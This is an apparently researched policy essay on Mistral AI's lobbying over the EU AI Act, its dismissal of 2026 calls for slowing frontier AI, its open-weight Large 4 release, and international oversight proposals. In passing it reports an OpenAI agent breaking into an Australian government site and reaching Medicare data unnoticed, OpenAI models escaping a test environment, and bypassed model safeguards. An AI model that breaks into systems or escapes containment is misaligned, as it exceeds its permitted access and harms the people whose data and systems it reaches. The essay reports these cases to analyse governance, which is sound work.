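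The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether Microsoft and Mistral had already been preparing their partnership during the negotiations. He wrote that people involved in the talks had noticed the big American companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front, in breach of the rules on lobbying transparency and conflicts of interest. The Commission also announced it would look at the partnership under competition law. Corporate Europe Observatory's account of the complaint includes no reply from Mistral.

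The accusation has a weakness regardless of Mistral's reply, because Parliament's text would have been costly for the company, which gave it reason to oppose the text without any payment from Microsoft. Microsoft's investment was also small compared with the €105 million that Mistral had raised within weeks of its founding.

The two companies also made different public demands. By October 2023 Microsoft was asking governments to put duties on "only the most capable category" of models, while the joint paper of November opposed even those duties. Microsoft would have gained from the paper's proposal, which would have exempted GPT-4 as well. Microsoft therefore had a reason to welcome Mistral's campaign, but there is no public evidence that it directed or paid for the campaign.

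### Two more years

A year later, Mensch still sounded relaxed about the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in March that he called it premature and too focused on technology, but "in a workable state", and thought the fragmentation of the European market was a bigger problem. Yet on 3 July 2025, Mistral joined Airbus, ASML and other large companies in asking the Commission for a two-year pause before key obligations took effect (MLex, *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*, 2025). The companies wanted a reasonable time to comply and wanted the rules simplified further.

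The companies were right that time was short. The Commission published the Code of Practice only on 10 July, and the duties for general-purpose models were to begin on 2 August, so a developer that waited for the Code had 23 days to adapt to it. This was a reason to delay the duties by some months, but the companies asked for much more than that.

The Commission did not grant the pause, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule. Mistral signed the Code that summer, apparently including all three chapters, since the Commission lists only xAI as a partial signatory.

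Mistral had reason to sign the Code even though it had asked for a delay. Once the duties were certain to apply, signing was the easiest way to show compliance, and it helped Mistral look reliable to the banks and ministries it sells to. Mistral also does not seem to have led the effort to weaken the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl investigated the drafting and blamed large technology companies, particularly American ones, for weakening it (Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*).

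### The playbook and the Digital Omnibus

Mistral's 2026 policy playbook is milder in tone than the letter. In it, Mistral asks for clearer documentation requirements, a single online portal for reports under several laws, and an exemption from any duty that a company has already met in equivalent form under another law. It does not ask the EU to drop the duties for general-purpose models.

Mistral also wants the EU to make the availability of standards and guidelines "a prerequisite for the application of new rules". If the EU had followed this principle from the start, the duties for general-purpose models might not apply yet, because the European standards for them are still missing. Mistral may mean this requirement only for future laws, but the requirement would give any company that helps write standards a reason to write them slowly.

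In the playbook, Mistral is much keener on rules that would help European suppliers. It wants public bodies, which spend €2 trillion a year, to favour companies under European control when they buy AI and other critical technologies. To qualify, a supplier would need its seat in the EU, decision-making free of foreign control, and a substantial part of its staff or production in Europe. EU institutions would have to justify using foreign AI when a workable European alternative existed. Mistral also proposes that AI providers with revenues above €500 million publish independently verified environmental assessments before they can bid for public contracts. This heavy reporting duty would fall first on Mistral's American competitors.

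O takes a similar view of cloud computing rules. He told French deputies that it would be absurd if the highest level of France's security certificate for cloud services did not demand maximum security, according to the Assemblée nationale. French officials have long seen that certificate as protection against foreign control of data. The strict rules that Mistral and its adviser favour tend to be those that would cost foreign companies more.

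The EU did simplify the AI Act in 2026, but mostly for the benefit of companies other than Mistral. The EU AI Act Newsletter reports that negotiations on the Digital Omnibus broke down that spring. Parliament's centre-right, with German support, wanted makers of machinery and medical devices to follow the laws for their own sectors instead of the AI Act, and several governments and the centre-left objected. The draft would have postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and banned apps that create fake nude images. The dispute was about companies that put AI into products and hardly involved general-purpose models.

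The final law followed the same pattern and appears to have left the duties of model developers unchanged. Mistral gained indirectly from the later deadlines for high-risk systems, because hospitals or banks that use its models in such systems have more time to comply. In August 2026 the company also registered to lobby on the German law implementing the AI Act, and described its aim as implementation that favours innovation and involves little bureaucracy (Lobbyregister's *Nationale Umsetzung AI Act* (2026)).

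### Who tipped the scales

Mistral's later lobbying had little visible effect, so the dispute is about its lobbying in 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" by using their privileged access to turn France and Germany against Parliament's text. In a statement with LobbyControl and the French group Observatoire des Multinationales, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) said that lobbying had left general-purpose AI "largely exempted from the rules".

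That last claim is too strong, given the duties that the AI Office now enforces. But there is a serious case that Mistral had influence. The French government listened to the company and adopted its main argument. IAPP reports that France and Germany told the other negotiators that home-grown firms such as Mistral, which had 22 employees, would suffer, and the governments used this as a reason to hold up the law.

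The argument shared by Mistral and the joint paper is the weakest part of the evidence for Mistral's influence, because others made it too. Microsoft had told the Commission in March 2023, before Mistral existed, that regulation should focus on the risk of applications "and not on the technology". OpenAI had said the same before it released ChatGPT. Fifteen trade associations led by CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, repeated the demand during the final negotiations. The argument in the joint paper could have come from any of these sources, or from officials who already believed it.

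American companies also lobbied on a far larger scale. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI reported by members of the European Parliament in 2023, up to mid-October, including 185 with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials had 84 meetings with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles.

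The effect of this lobbying is less clear. Parliament had at first considered treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, then chose the lighter separate article. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes that change to the American lobbying. Wang concludes from the same text that Parliament had resisted the Americans, because the article was still strict and had no exemption for open models. Both descriptions are accurate, since Parliament dropped one burden and added others. But if the Americans had already won a large concession by June, Mistral played a smaller part in weakening the law than Corporate Europe Observatory's later account suggests.

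Germany had its own reasons, including the government's enthusiastic support for Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, and Andrulis was a guest at the cabinet's summer retreat. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, wanted Europe to compete "in the top AI league worldwide" and thought this required regulating only the uses of AI (Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023)).

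German business wanted lighter rules too. The German AI Association (2023) complained in July that Parliament's approach was disproportionate and said that Europe had to be able to provide its own systems. In October Bitkom and Numeum (2023), the leading digital industry associations of Germany and France, jointly called for rules that would strengthen European competitiveness. Italy signed the November paper although neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha was Italian, so its government evidently found the argument attractive even without a national champion of their kind.

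Wang's thesis is the most systematic attempt to separate these causes. Wang uses process tracing, which means reconstructing events in order and checking at each step whether the supposed cause could have produced the next event. The thesis follows the draft law from June 2022 to December 2023 through official texts, companies' position papers, meeting records and press reports. It tries to explain why the richest companies lobbied hard for a year and got little, while two small ones joined late and the draft soon changed in their favour.

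Wang then compares three possible explanations with the record. Wang finds good support for the first, that the small firms had a channel to their governments that others lacked. Wang rejects the second, that they used different tactics or arguments, because both groups combined private meetings with public pressure and warned that strict rules would damage European competitiveness. The evidence is indirect for the third, that officials found the small firms more credible. Mistral and Aleph Alpha offered less technical information than Google or OpenAI, but they competed with the American companies and represented the hope of technological sovereignty, so officials had less reason to suspect them.

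When Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, the industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, replied that the rules were not negotiable, and Altman withdrew the threat within days. The French government, by contrast, took up O's cause when he said that the same law would kill European models. As late as May 2026, the deputy who opened a parliamentary hearing with Mensch told him that many hopes rested on his company, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026).

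But there are reasons to doubt Wang's finding about exclusive access. Wang infers it partly from how few records there are of American companies lobbying national governments. Those governments disclose far fewer of their meetings than the Commission does, so the records may be few only because little is disclosed. Documents released by the Swedish government show that Google, Microsoft and Meta sent their proposals to member states, and American chief executives met several heads of government that year. Wang's account of Mistral and Aleph Alpha also relies heavily on the campaign groups whose claim the thesis appears to confirm.

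The legislative stage also helps explain the timing. Until June 2023, Parliament was writing its position, and a company had to persuade its members. After that, Parliament had to agree on the law with national governments, so access to the Élysée became much more useful. Mistral was founded just in time to benefit. Its campaign might have achieved little a year earlier, however good its access.

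France might also have protected Mistral without being asked. Macron wanted a French AI industry, and any competent official could see that a small developer would struggle with Parliament's text. In that case, the company's existence mattered more than its lobbying. O and Mensch probably did harden the French position and supply arguments for it, because France went from calling the rules too strict to opposing binding rules altogether. But Parliament would probably have had to give up a good part of its text even if Mistral had stayed silent, since Germany and Italy sided with France and the American companies were pushing in the same direction. Mistral most plausibly influenced the lighter treatment of open models, since it had raised the subject with members of Parliament and stood to gain more than almost anyone.

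### The case for lighter rules

Mistral's position rests partly on a reasonable argument about costs, though its critics tend to treat it as self-interest presented as patriotism. Writing a risk analysis takes roughly the same work whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If Parliament's text had required five full-time people (an invented figure), they would have made up nearly a quarter of Mistral's staff in 2023, but a negligible share of Microsoft's more than 200,000 employees. A rule that looks equal can therefore protect the largest companies from competition. Mensch made this complaint in November 2023, when he asked for rules that did not give an unfair advantage to established companies, none of which were European.

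Mistral's first investors could have paid five salaries many times over, so money was only part of the problem. Very few engineers could test a model properly, and they were also supposed to be building the next one. Legal uncertainty made matters worse. A large company can release a model, argue with the regulator for two years and pay a fine if it loses, but a start-up's investors may not wait that long.

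The second part of the argument is that Parliament's text would have undermined the law's purpose by making Europe more dependent on foreign models and therefore less safe. Wang quotes a Commission briefing for a meeting with Mistral, which put the American share of foundation models at 73 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent, and warned that this dependence limited Europe's control over its technology. If strict rules eliminated the few European developers, the EU would have no supplier whose engineers, headquarters and servers were within reach of its courts. Its companies would then depend on models that a foreign government can switch off, as Washington did in June 2026.

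The argument about dependence is stronger than the one about safety. The EU can impose safety duties on American models as a condition of selling them in Europe, whether or not Mistral survives. Parliament's text never became law, so nobody can check the prediction that it would have destroyed European developers. When Mensch called the Act manageable, he meant the softened version, so his remark does not show that he had exaggerated.

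Regulating only uses would also have shifted the burden to other European companies. A small company in Lisbon that builds a hospital tool on someone else's model cannot inspect the training data or repeat the safety tests. If the developer has no duty to document the model, the small company must guess how it was trained and tested, yet remains legally responsible for the result. Europe has many more such companies than developers of large models. Parliament's documentation duty was partly for the benefit of these smaller companies, and Mistral's argument about the burden on small firms applies to them at least as well as to Mistral.

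A threshold deals with most of the cost problem because it spares small developers the heaviest duties without exempting the most capable models. France, Germany and Italy opposed a threshold in November 2023, when it would have helped Mistral against its American competitors. Mistral has since raised €3 billion in a single round and has probably trained a model above the threshold. Five compliance staff would no longer be a quarter of its workforce, and the argument that regulation burdens small companies now applies more to start-ups that might one day compete with Mistral than to Mistral itself.

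## The case that Mistral's interests weaken Europe's position

In 2023, Mistral lobbied over a European law. Its interests could also hurt Europe in three ways in talks with other governments.

Mistral may give officials slanted advice. A mandatory safety test takes up its engineers' time and delays its income, while everyone shares the benefit of a lower chance of disaster. Mistral can tilt the discussion without lying by describing the burdens, which it knows in detail, and saying little about the benefit. An official who has never trained a model will have trouble noticing the omission.

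The French government may become an advocate for Mistral, because it owns part of the company through the state investment bank Bpifrance, buys its software and promotes it abroad. Talks between rivals often need a neutral broker that the others trust because it has nothing to gain from its own proposals. France cannot easily fill that role on subjects that affect Mistral.

Other governments may discount Europe's requests. If the EU urges American and Chinese companies to slow down while its own leading developer refuses to, those governments have reason to suspect that Europe wants time to catch up.

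### The September calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers asked for restraint. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had just left Anthropic, saying that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Later that month it emerged that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June and reached Medicare data. *Our industry sees the risks and is concerned* (Forsdick, 2026) reports that nobody noticed the breach for three months.

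Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most detailed proposal, in an online essay urging developers to improve their models more slowly. *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that he also asked for an antitrust waiver, because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on a slowdown. He wanted independent evaluators to work permanently inside the leading companies, with offices, access badges and company laptops. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. Amodei wanted democracies to coordinate first and then seek terms with authoritarian governments, though he admitted that China's cooperation would be hard to get.

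Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development should be "slower than it otherwise could be", but said this did not mean stopping. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also backed Amodei. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, opposed a coordinated slowdown.

They had also promised less than the headlines suggested. Anthropic and OpenAI had already endorsed the option of a pause earlier in the year, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) noted that their support depended on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under verifiable terms, and that no company had offered to go first. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators was firmer because it made that promise without waiting for anyone else.

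### Mensch's answer

Mensch had formed his view of such calls before September. In June he accused his American rivals of a "marketing of fear" and said they wanted regulation to entrench monopolies, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). After Amodei's essay, Mistral said in a statement that some incumbents were "using this moment to consolidate their market position". On 29 September Mensch told CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". CNBC added that Mistral had no plans to slow down. Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026) reproduces much of the interview.

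He argues that an agent with many tools can do things nobody expected, so whoever runs it must contain and monitor it. The year's incidents fit this account quite well. OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in July, and its agent's visit to the Australian website went unnoticed for three months. Training the next model more slowly would not have sealed the test environment or made anyone read the logs. On this view, companies that failed to take basic precautions are now asking the whole industry to bear the consequences.

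Mensch also distrusts leading AI developers who ask for restraint. If every developer slows down equally, the leaders stay ahead and keep their customers. Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI in Darmstadt with no stake in Mistral, shares this suspicion. He told Loeve and colleagues that Amodei's plan amounted to "regulatory capture", in which rules serve the firms they are meant to restrain. He objected that a few companies would decide what counts as dangerous, choose their own inspectors and escape competition law.

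Mensch's recommendation to contain agents is sound, but it does not rule out a slowdown. Developers may need time to build better monitoring, and more capable models could be harder to contain. His charge of negligence is also a good argument for Amodei's evaluators, who could notice from inside the company that nobody was reading the logs. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, endorsed the evaluators even though he wanted the industry to accelerate.

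Mistral can be suspected of self-interest too. A slowdown that bound only the most advanced developers would help Mistral catch up, so the company has most to fear from one that covers everyone. It had also just raised €3 billion to train larger models, and a promise to slow down would have been awkward to explain to its investors. Mistral also sells the remedy Mensch recommends. He told CNBC that the company provides its customers with systems to monitor their agents.

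His other advice fits the same pattern. In July he urged businesses to choose open models because closed-model providers keep customers' data and compete with them, a pitch that Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, said "ends at Mistral's door". In October he warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*.

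None of this makes Mensch wrong. He had warned for years that Washington could cut off access to American models. That warning served his business, but in June Washington did cut off access. His slant is easier to see in what he leaves out. In his reported remarks on the slowdown, he explained how restraint would affect competition, but not how dangerous a model would have to be before Mistral itself stopped.

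### Releasing the weights of Large 4

A month after the CNBC interview, Mistral released the weights of Large 4, its strongest model for cybersecurity. Mistral says the model does defensive work "without unnecessary refusals" but refuses 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests. It measured refusal rates of 94 percent for the Chinese model Kimi K3 and 51 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same prompts.

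*Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mistral's developers saw that Large 4 might help with real attacks, though it refused attempts on live targets while they were monitoring requests. The company is preparing a separate version for vetted corporate partners, who will use it to imitate attackers and look for weaknesses. They may test only their own systems or those whose owners have explicitly agreed.

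These precautions are hard to reconcile with the open release. Only partners that Mistral has vetted can use its version for advanced security testing, but its licence lets anyone train the public weights further, which can undo many of the refusals. Mistral can observe requests on its own servers but not on a copy that someone runs at home, where the monitoring that Mensch recommends depends on whoever downloaded the model.

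Mistral justifies the release by arguing that defenders need a model nobody can take from them. Hugging Face's trouble with closed models in July supports this argument, and Mistral adds that losing access during an incident is a security risk. Mistral's Pierre Stock told Nolan that once the weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". Attackers already get around the safeguards of closed models, so strict refusals may hinder defenders more than criminals. Stanciuc reports that some customers already use Large 4 to run agents that probe their own applications for vulnerabilities.

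Critics of open weights worry that Mistral also cannot cut off a criminal. When researchers bypassed the safeguards of Fable 5, Anthropic could switch the model off and add a filter. If someone finds a similar problem in Large 4, Mistral can fix the next version, but the old one will stay in circulation.

The release of Large 4 probably added little danger. Attackers had other choices, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, both open-weight models, score higher on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index. But this defense does little to help Europe in diplomacy. Every open-weight developer can excuse its own release by pointing to another developer's model, and governments would need a common rule to stop this. A European negotiator who proposed such a rule would first have to explain why Large 4 was released.

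### What Mistral promised in Seoul

On paper, Mistral has already accepted a limit on the models it develops and deploys. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it was one of 16 developers that committed to publishing safety frameworks, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and China’s Zhipu.ai among expanded signatories*. Each company agreed to set out the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" and how it would stay below them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* adds that the companies were to release the thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

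Mistral promised to stop under certain conditions but did not say what they were. The Midas Project (2025), which tracked the Seoul commitments, found just after the French summit that most signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. By the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with a published framework, including Meta and xAI, and listed Mistral among six signatories that had not produced one. Mistral does not appear to have published a framework since.

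In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, a panel of seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies from A to F, and Mistral came last.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | F | F |
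| Information sharing | B+ | B- | D- | D- |
| Overall | C+ | C | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute told Mistral to publish a full framework and improve its weak results on safety tests, and wrote that the company's leadership "consistently downplays" the risks of frontier models. The institute campaigns on AI risk. Its reviewers relied on public documents and a survey that Mistral did not complete, so a company that takes precautions without disclosing them would score badly. The evidence ends in early June, before the release of Large 4. Even so, the lack of a framework is a fact that does not depend on the reviewers' opinion of Mistral.

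Mistral has no frontier safety framework, but most of its rivals' frameworks are poor, and having one would not guarantee much by itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of the twelve published frameworks, found commitments so vague that readers could hardly predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would score 54 percent, and the median score was about a third of that.

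Mistral's published safety results for Large 4 are also narrow. The refusal rate does not measure what the model could do if someone removed its refusals. The cybersecurity scores come closer to measuring this. Mistral reported that the preview solved 93 percent of the 40 exercises in Cybench, which are taken from security competitions. The company published this score as a selling point, but an evaluator would treat it as a measure of danger. Mistral does not seem to have published comparable results on biological weapons, loss of human control or manipulation, the other main dangers in the EU's Code of Practice.

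### What the law now requires

Large 4 is probably above the AI Act's compute threshold. If so, Mistral had to notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties on risk and security, despite the open licence. The model is also too new for the grace period that runs until August 2027.

As a signatory of the Code's safety chapter, Mistral should also have written a framework with measurable tiers of risk and sent the AI Office a report justifying the release. For a report on an open-weight model to be useful, Mistral would have to assume that some users will train the model to stop refusing requests, and explain how the company can watch for serious incidents on machines it does not control.

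Mistral may have done all this without publishing it, since the Code requires public summaries only in limited cases. The AI Office could already have the thresholds that Mistral promised to make public in early 2025. That would satisfy European regulators, but officials in Washington or Beijing would still be unable to read them.

When a company publishes its safety policy, critics can compare later versions with it and spot retreats. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. The policy has not become steadily stricter. The Future of Life Institute criticised version 3.0 for retreating from an earlier commitment to pause, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened theirs too. Critics cannot check Mistral in this way because it has given them no text to compare.

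### France as shareholder and host

The Seoul thresholds were due at the Paris summit in February 2025. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* contrasts this summit with the earlier ones, which had concentrated on safety. Macron used the Paris meeting to attract investment and present a "third way" in AI governance beyond American or Chinese leadership. Mistral had a "starring role", according to Schenker's *Startup Of The Week*. Kowatek's *Mistral gets down to business* reports that Nicolas Dufourcq, the head of Bpifrance, called the company "Europe's chance" and said that "everyone has to work with Mistral".

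A host without a stake in the matter could have opened the summit by asking the Seoul signatories for their missing frameworks. If France had done this, it would have embarrassed its own national champion, Mistral. France therefore had a conflict of interest, but there is no evidence that this is why it stayed quiet, and Macron wanted investment whether or not Mistral had kept its promises.

The clearest case of a French minister taking Mistral's side came in September 2026, when Roland Lescure, the finance minister, told Reuters that he could "clearly see their self-interest" in the American companies' wish to make those behind them slow down. Mistral's argument was almost exactly the same. A mediator could share this suspicion but would be unwise to voice it, because any agreement needs the American companies' cooperation.

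Germany's reaction makes it harder to blame the shareholding. Its digital ministry said that halting AI development was unrealistic because Europe needs digital sovereignty, even though Germany no longer had a developer like Mistral to protect. A wish to depend less on American technology seems enough to make a government oppose a halt. In France, Mistral probably strengthens that wish and gives ministers examples to cite.

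### Whether other governments hold it against Europe

That same month, Commission President von der Leyen called for pacing frontier AI development and said the EU's rules put it in a position to shape global efforts. Outsiders following the news would have heard her ask for restraint while a French minister and Europe's leading AI company questioned the motives of those offering it.

Opponents of regulation in Washington were using similar arguments. Constantin reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". Emil Michael of the Pentagon spoke of a "coordinated campaign" of fearmongering. Either man could now quote Mensch to dismiss a European proposal.

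There is no well-known case of a foreign official doing so. The Trump administration rejects international rules for its own reasons, and would presumably still reject them if Mistral published an excellent framework. The damage is more likely to come later, if Congress or another president becomes interested in an agreement. A senator drafting limits for American developers would want to know whether Mistral faced the same ones. Meta's refusal is less awkward for the US government, which is not asking anyone to slow down.

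If Europe were accused of favoring Mistral, it could reasonably reply that the AI Act applies to Mistral as it does to OpenAI, regardless of what Mensch tells reporters. That reply would be much weaker if the EU raised the compute threshold just enough to exempt Mistral from the stricter duties. Europe's credibility therefore depends less on Mistral's attitude than on whether governments change the law to suit the company.

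### Why a slanted adviser can still be useful

American companies also lobby, and their government still learns from them. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind's, OpenAI's and xAI's reassuring public messages did not match their commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. Yet few people would argue that US officials should stop talking to OpenAI. Those officials will probably also learn a good deal from the early access to models that Anthropic promised them after the June order.

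The comparison makes Europe's position look slightly better than it is, though. American officials can hear opposing views from Amodei and Zuckerberg, who both run companies that train very large models. European officials have only one near-frontier developer of their own. They can also ask the American companies, but those companies have their own bias on questions about American power.

Officials can allow for a bias they know about, up to a point. If Mistral says an outside test would delay a release by eight weeks, and officials have learned that it tends to double such figures, they can assume four. On the compute threshold, they can compare Mistral's case for a higher number with that of a rival that wants Mistral covered. But all developers would like regulators to believe that testing is expensive, so asking more of them would not correct an inflated estimate. Officials would need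 to ask someone who runs tests but does not sell models. Allowing for bias also would not alert them to a danger that no company has mentioned.

The Commission has already tried one remedy by appointing independent experts to lead the nine-month drafting of the Code's safety chapter, as they explain in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies could comment on the drafts but did not decide the final text. Campaigners still accused large technology firms of weakening it, so the method reduces a company's influence without removing it.

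National governments can hold back an agreement even when the Commission wants one, and Mistral's closest allies are in the French government. The best evidence that Mistral does not control Europe's position is that the Commission kept seeking global rules through the autumn of 2026, although Mensch had dismissed the debate behind them. But this does not show that the French government would act as independently of Mistral.

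### Keeping the knowledge and limiting the slant

Disclosure would be an easy first step. When a company advises a government on AI risk, officials could record what it recommended and how much the proposed rule would cost the company. They could publish the record after the talks, since publishing it earlier might reveal Europe's negotiating position. National governments need a disclosure requirement more than the Commission does, because they disclose fewer of their meetings.

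Governments could also refuse to take a company's advice on safety rules until the company publishes its own framework. Mistral would then have to name the thresholds it promised in Seoul, and officials could compare its advice with the limits it accepts for itself.

Secondments, in which someone works for another organisation for a fixed period, could go in either direction. A Mistral engineer who joined the AI Office for a year would bring current knowledge. The state should pay the salary, and the engineer should stay out of decisions about Mistral and its direct competitors. Shares are a harder problem, because Mistral's value has risen so fast that few employees would sell their stake for a year in Brussels, and the engineer would still gain from a price rise if the shares were in a trust. It would be safer for such people to explain and test AI systems while others choose the rules.

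Sending officials into Mistral would avoid most of this. The arrangement could follow Amodei's plan for evaluators, but to meet Kersting's objection, the AI Office or INESIA, the French evaluation institute, would choose the evaluators rather than Mistral. They would see failed training runs and discarded safeguards themselves instead of relying on management's account. Some might grow too friendly with their hosts, so the posts should rotate. The AI Office has only 38 people working on AI safety and could not spare many, but two or three might be enough because Mistral is a small developer.

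Conflict-of-interest rules should separate giving evidence from making decisions. When Mensch and Cédric O sat on the French government's AI committee in 2023, they helped write advice on a subject in which they had a financial stake. The committee could have learned just as much by questioning them as witnesses. Similarly, the officials who manage the state's investment in Mistral through Bpifrance should not draft France's position on limits for AI developers.

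None of these rules would give Europe an answer when a foreign government asks why Mistral won't slow down. Mistral could provide one by promising to accept the same limits as the leading developers once its models come within, say, three months of theirs. The promise would require little of Mistral today, when it is probably more than six months behind, and it would show that Europe is not asking for time to overtake. Mensch has shown no sign of wanting to make it. But the French state is both a shareholder and a customer, and its armed forces could ask for the promise and a published safety framework before placing their next large order.

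## Whether governments need a home developer to have influence

Mistral's supporters and critics both think a government's influence on AI rules depends a good deal on its home developers. In 2026, several governments without a leading developer still tried to shape the talks. In older negotiations over the ozone layer and nuclear tests, countries with the relevant industry or weapons faced countries without them. These countries differ in too many ways for any of the cases to isolate the effect of one company. But one government that got far without a home producer would be enough to show that others can too.

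### The Finnish and Norwegian call

In September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that if the heads of three arms companies had announced they were losing control of what they made, governments would have stepped in. NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) links his concern to a warning posted on X the week before by Evan Hubinger, a team leader at Anthropic. Norway has no leading AI developer, but a public warning from an employee of an American one was enough to get its prime minister to phone his colleagues, though it gave him no guidance on what an inspector should measure.

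On 21 September 2026, Støre and Finland's leaders published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want mandatory testing before a company deploys a model, with enough access for qualified outsiders to assess the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

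The 22 original signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission. Ursula von der Leyen signed, as did Germany's Friedrich Merz, Canada's Mark Carney, and the leaders of Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

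On 1 September, before the appeal, a White House official said the United States would press other G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The United States was still rejecting any push for regulation in the week of the appeal, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). China does not seem to have replied in public. It proposed an AI cooperation organisation of its own in 2025, so it has little reason to adopt a Nordic one.

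Even so, the appeal had some effect. Seven weeks later, governments and AI companies cited it in a declaration they agreed in Paris. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). In November Britain, which had not joined the appeal at first, agreed in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to work more closely with Norway in areas including AI security and international governance.

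Having no developer may have helped Norway and Finland, because nobody could accuse Støre of trying to gain time for a Norwegian company. But the signatories gave nothing up, so their signatures are poor evidence of how Norway would fare in later negotiations. Someone will eventually have to define those thresholds, decide who measures them and persuade American companies to open their models.

France and Mistral had no visible part in the appeal. All the signatories were politicians, and France was not represented among the first of them. Neither were Britain and Japan, so it would be rash to blame Mistral for France's absence.

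### Canada's Technology Stability Board

In mid-September Carney said the world could use a "technology stability" body like the Financial Stability Board. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the idea with G20 countries on 18 September and with the G7 four days later. Solomon wants the body to evaluate AI models before companies release them, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

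The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the banking crisis. The board has no treaty behind it and cannot punish anyone. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including American and Chinese ones, agree on standards and review one another's progress. This works because national supervisors already have power over banks and choose to apply the standards. Most countries have no such supervisor for AI models. Canada's board would also examine models before release, which the Financial Stability Board does not do for bank products. To do so, it would need either the developers' consent or member states willing to keep untested models off their markets.

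Canada does not appear to have announced any founding members. The proposed board has support outside government. Uuk reports that the November open letter from The Future Society and other groups also asked EU leaders to back it. On 3 December Solomon told reporters that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The US objection to new oversight bodies would apply to this board, although the White House official made it before Carney's proposal. There is no well-known reply from China.

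Unlike Norway, Canada has a developer of some size. Toronto's Cohere trains its own models for businesses and governments, though it doesn't compete with the leading developers on capability. Solomon may well have consulted Cohere, but there are better explanations for the proposal. Carney chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018, so he knows how a body without legal powers gets things done. Yoshua Bengio, who helped pioneer the methods behind today's AI and addressed the UN on AI that same week, also lives in Canada.

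Cohere could also embarrass Canada. In June, Canada announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies, the Associated Press reported. A suspicious American could accuse Carney, as others accuse Macron, of wanting to restrain foreign companies while building up a domestic supplier.

### The Paris Call

France acted later and on different terms. On 9 November Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée that produced a declaration on AI safety. About 50 people took part by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the first governments to sign. France was the only one of the six that was not an original signatory of the September appeal. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain had joined by the next day, according to Government.nl.

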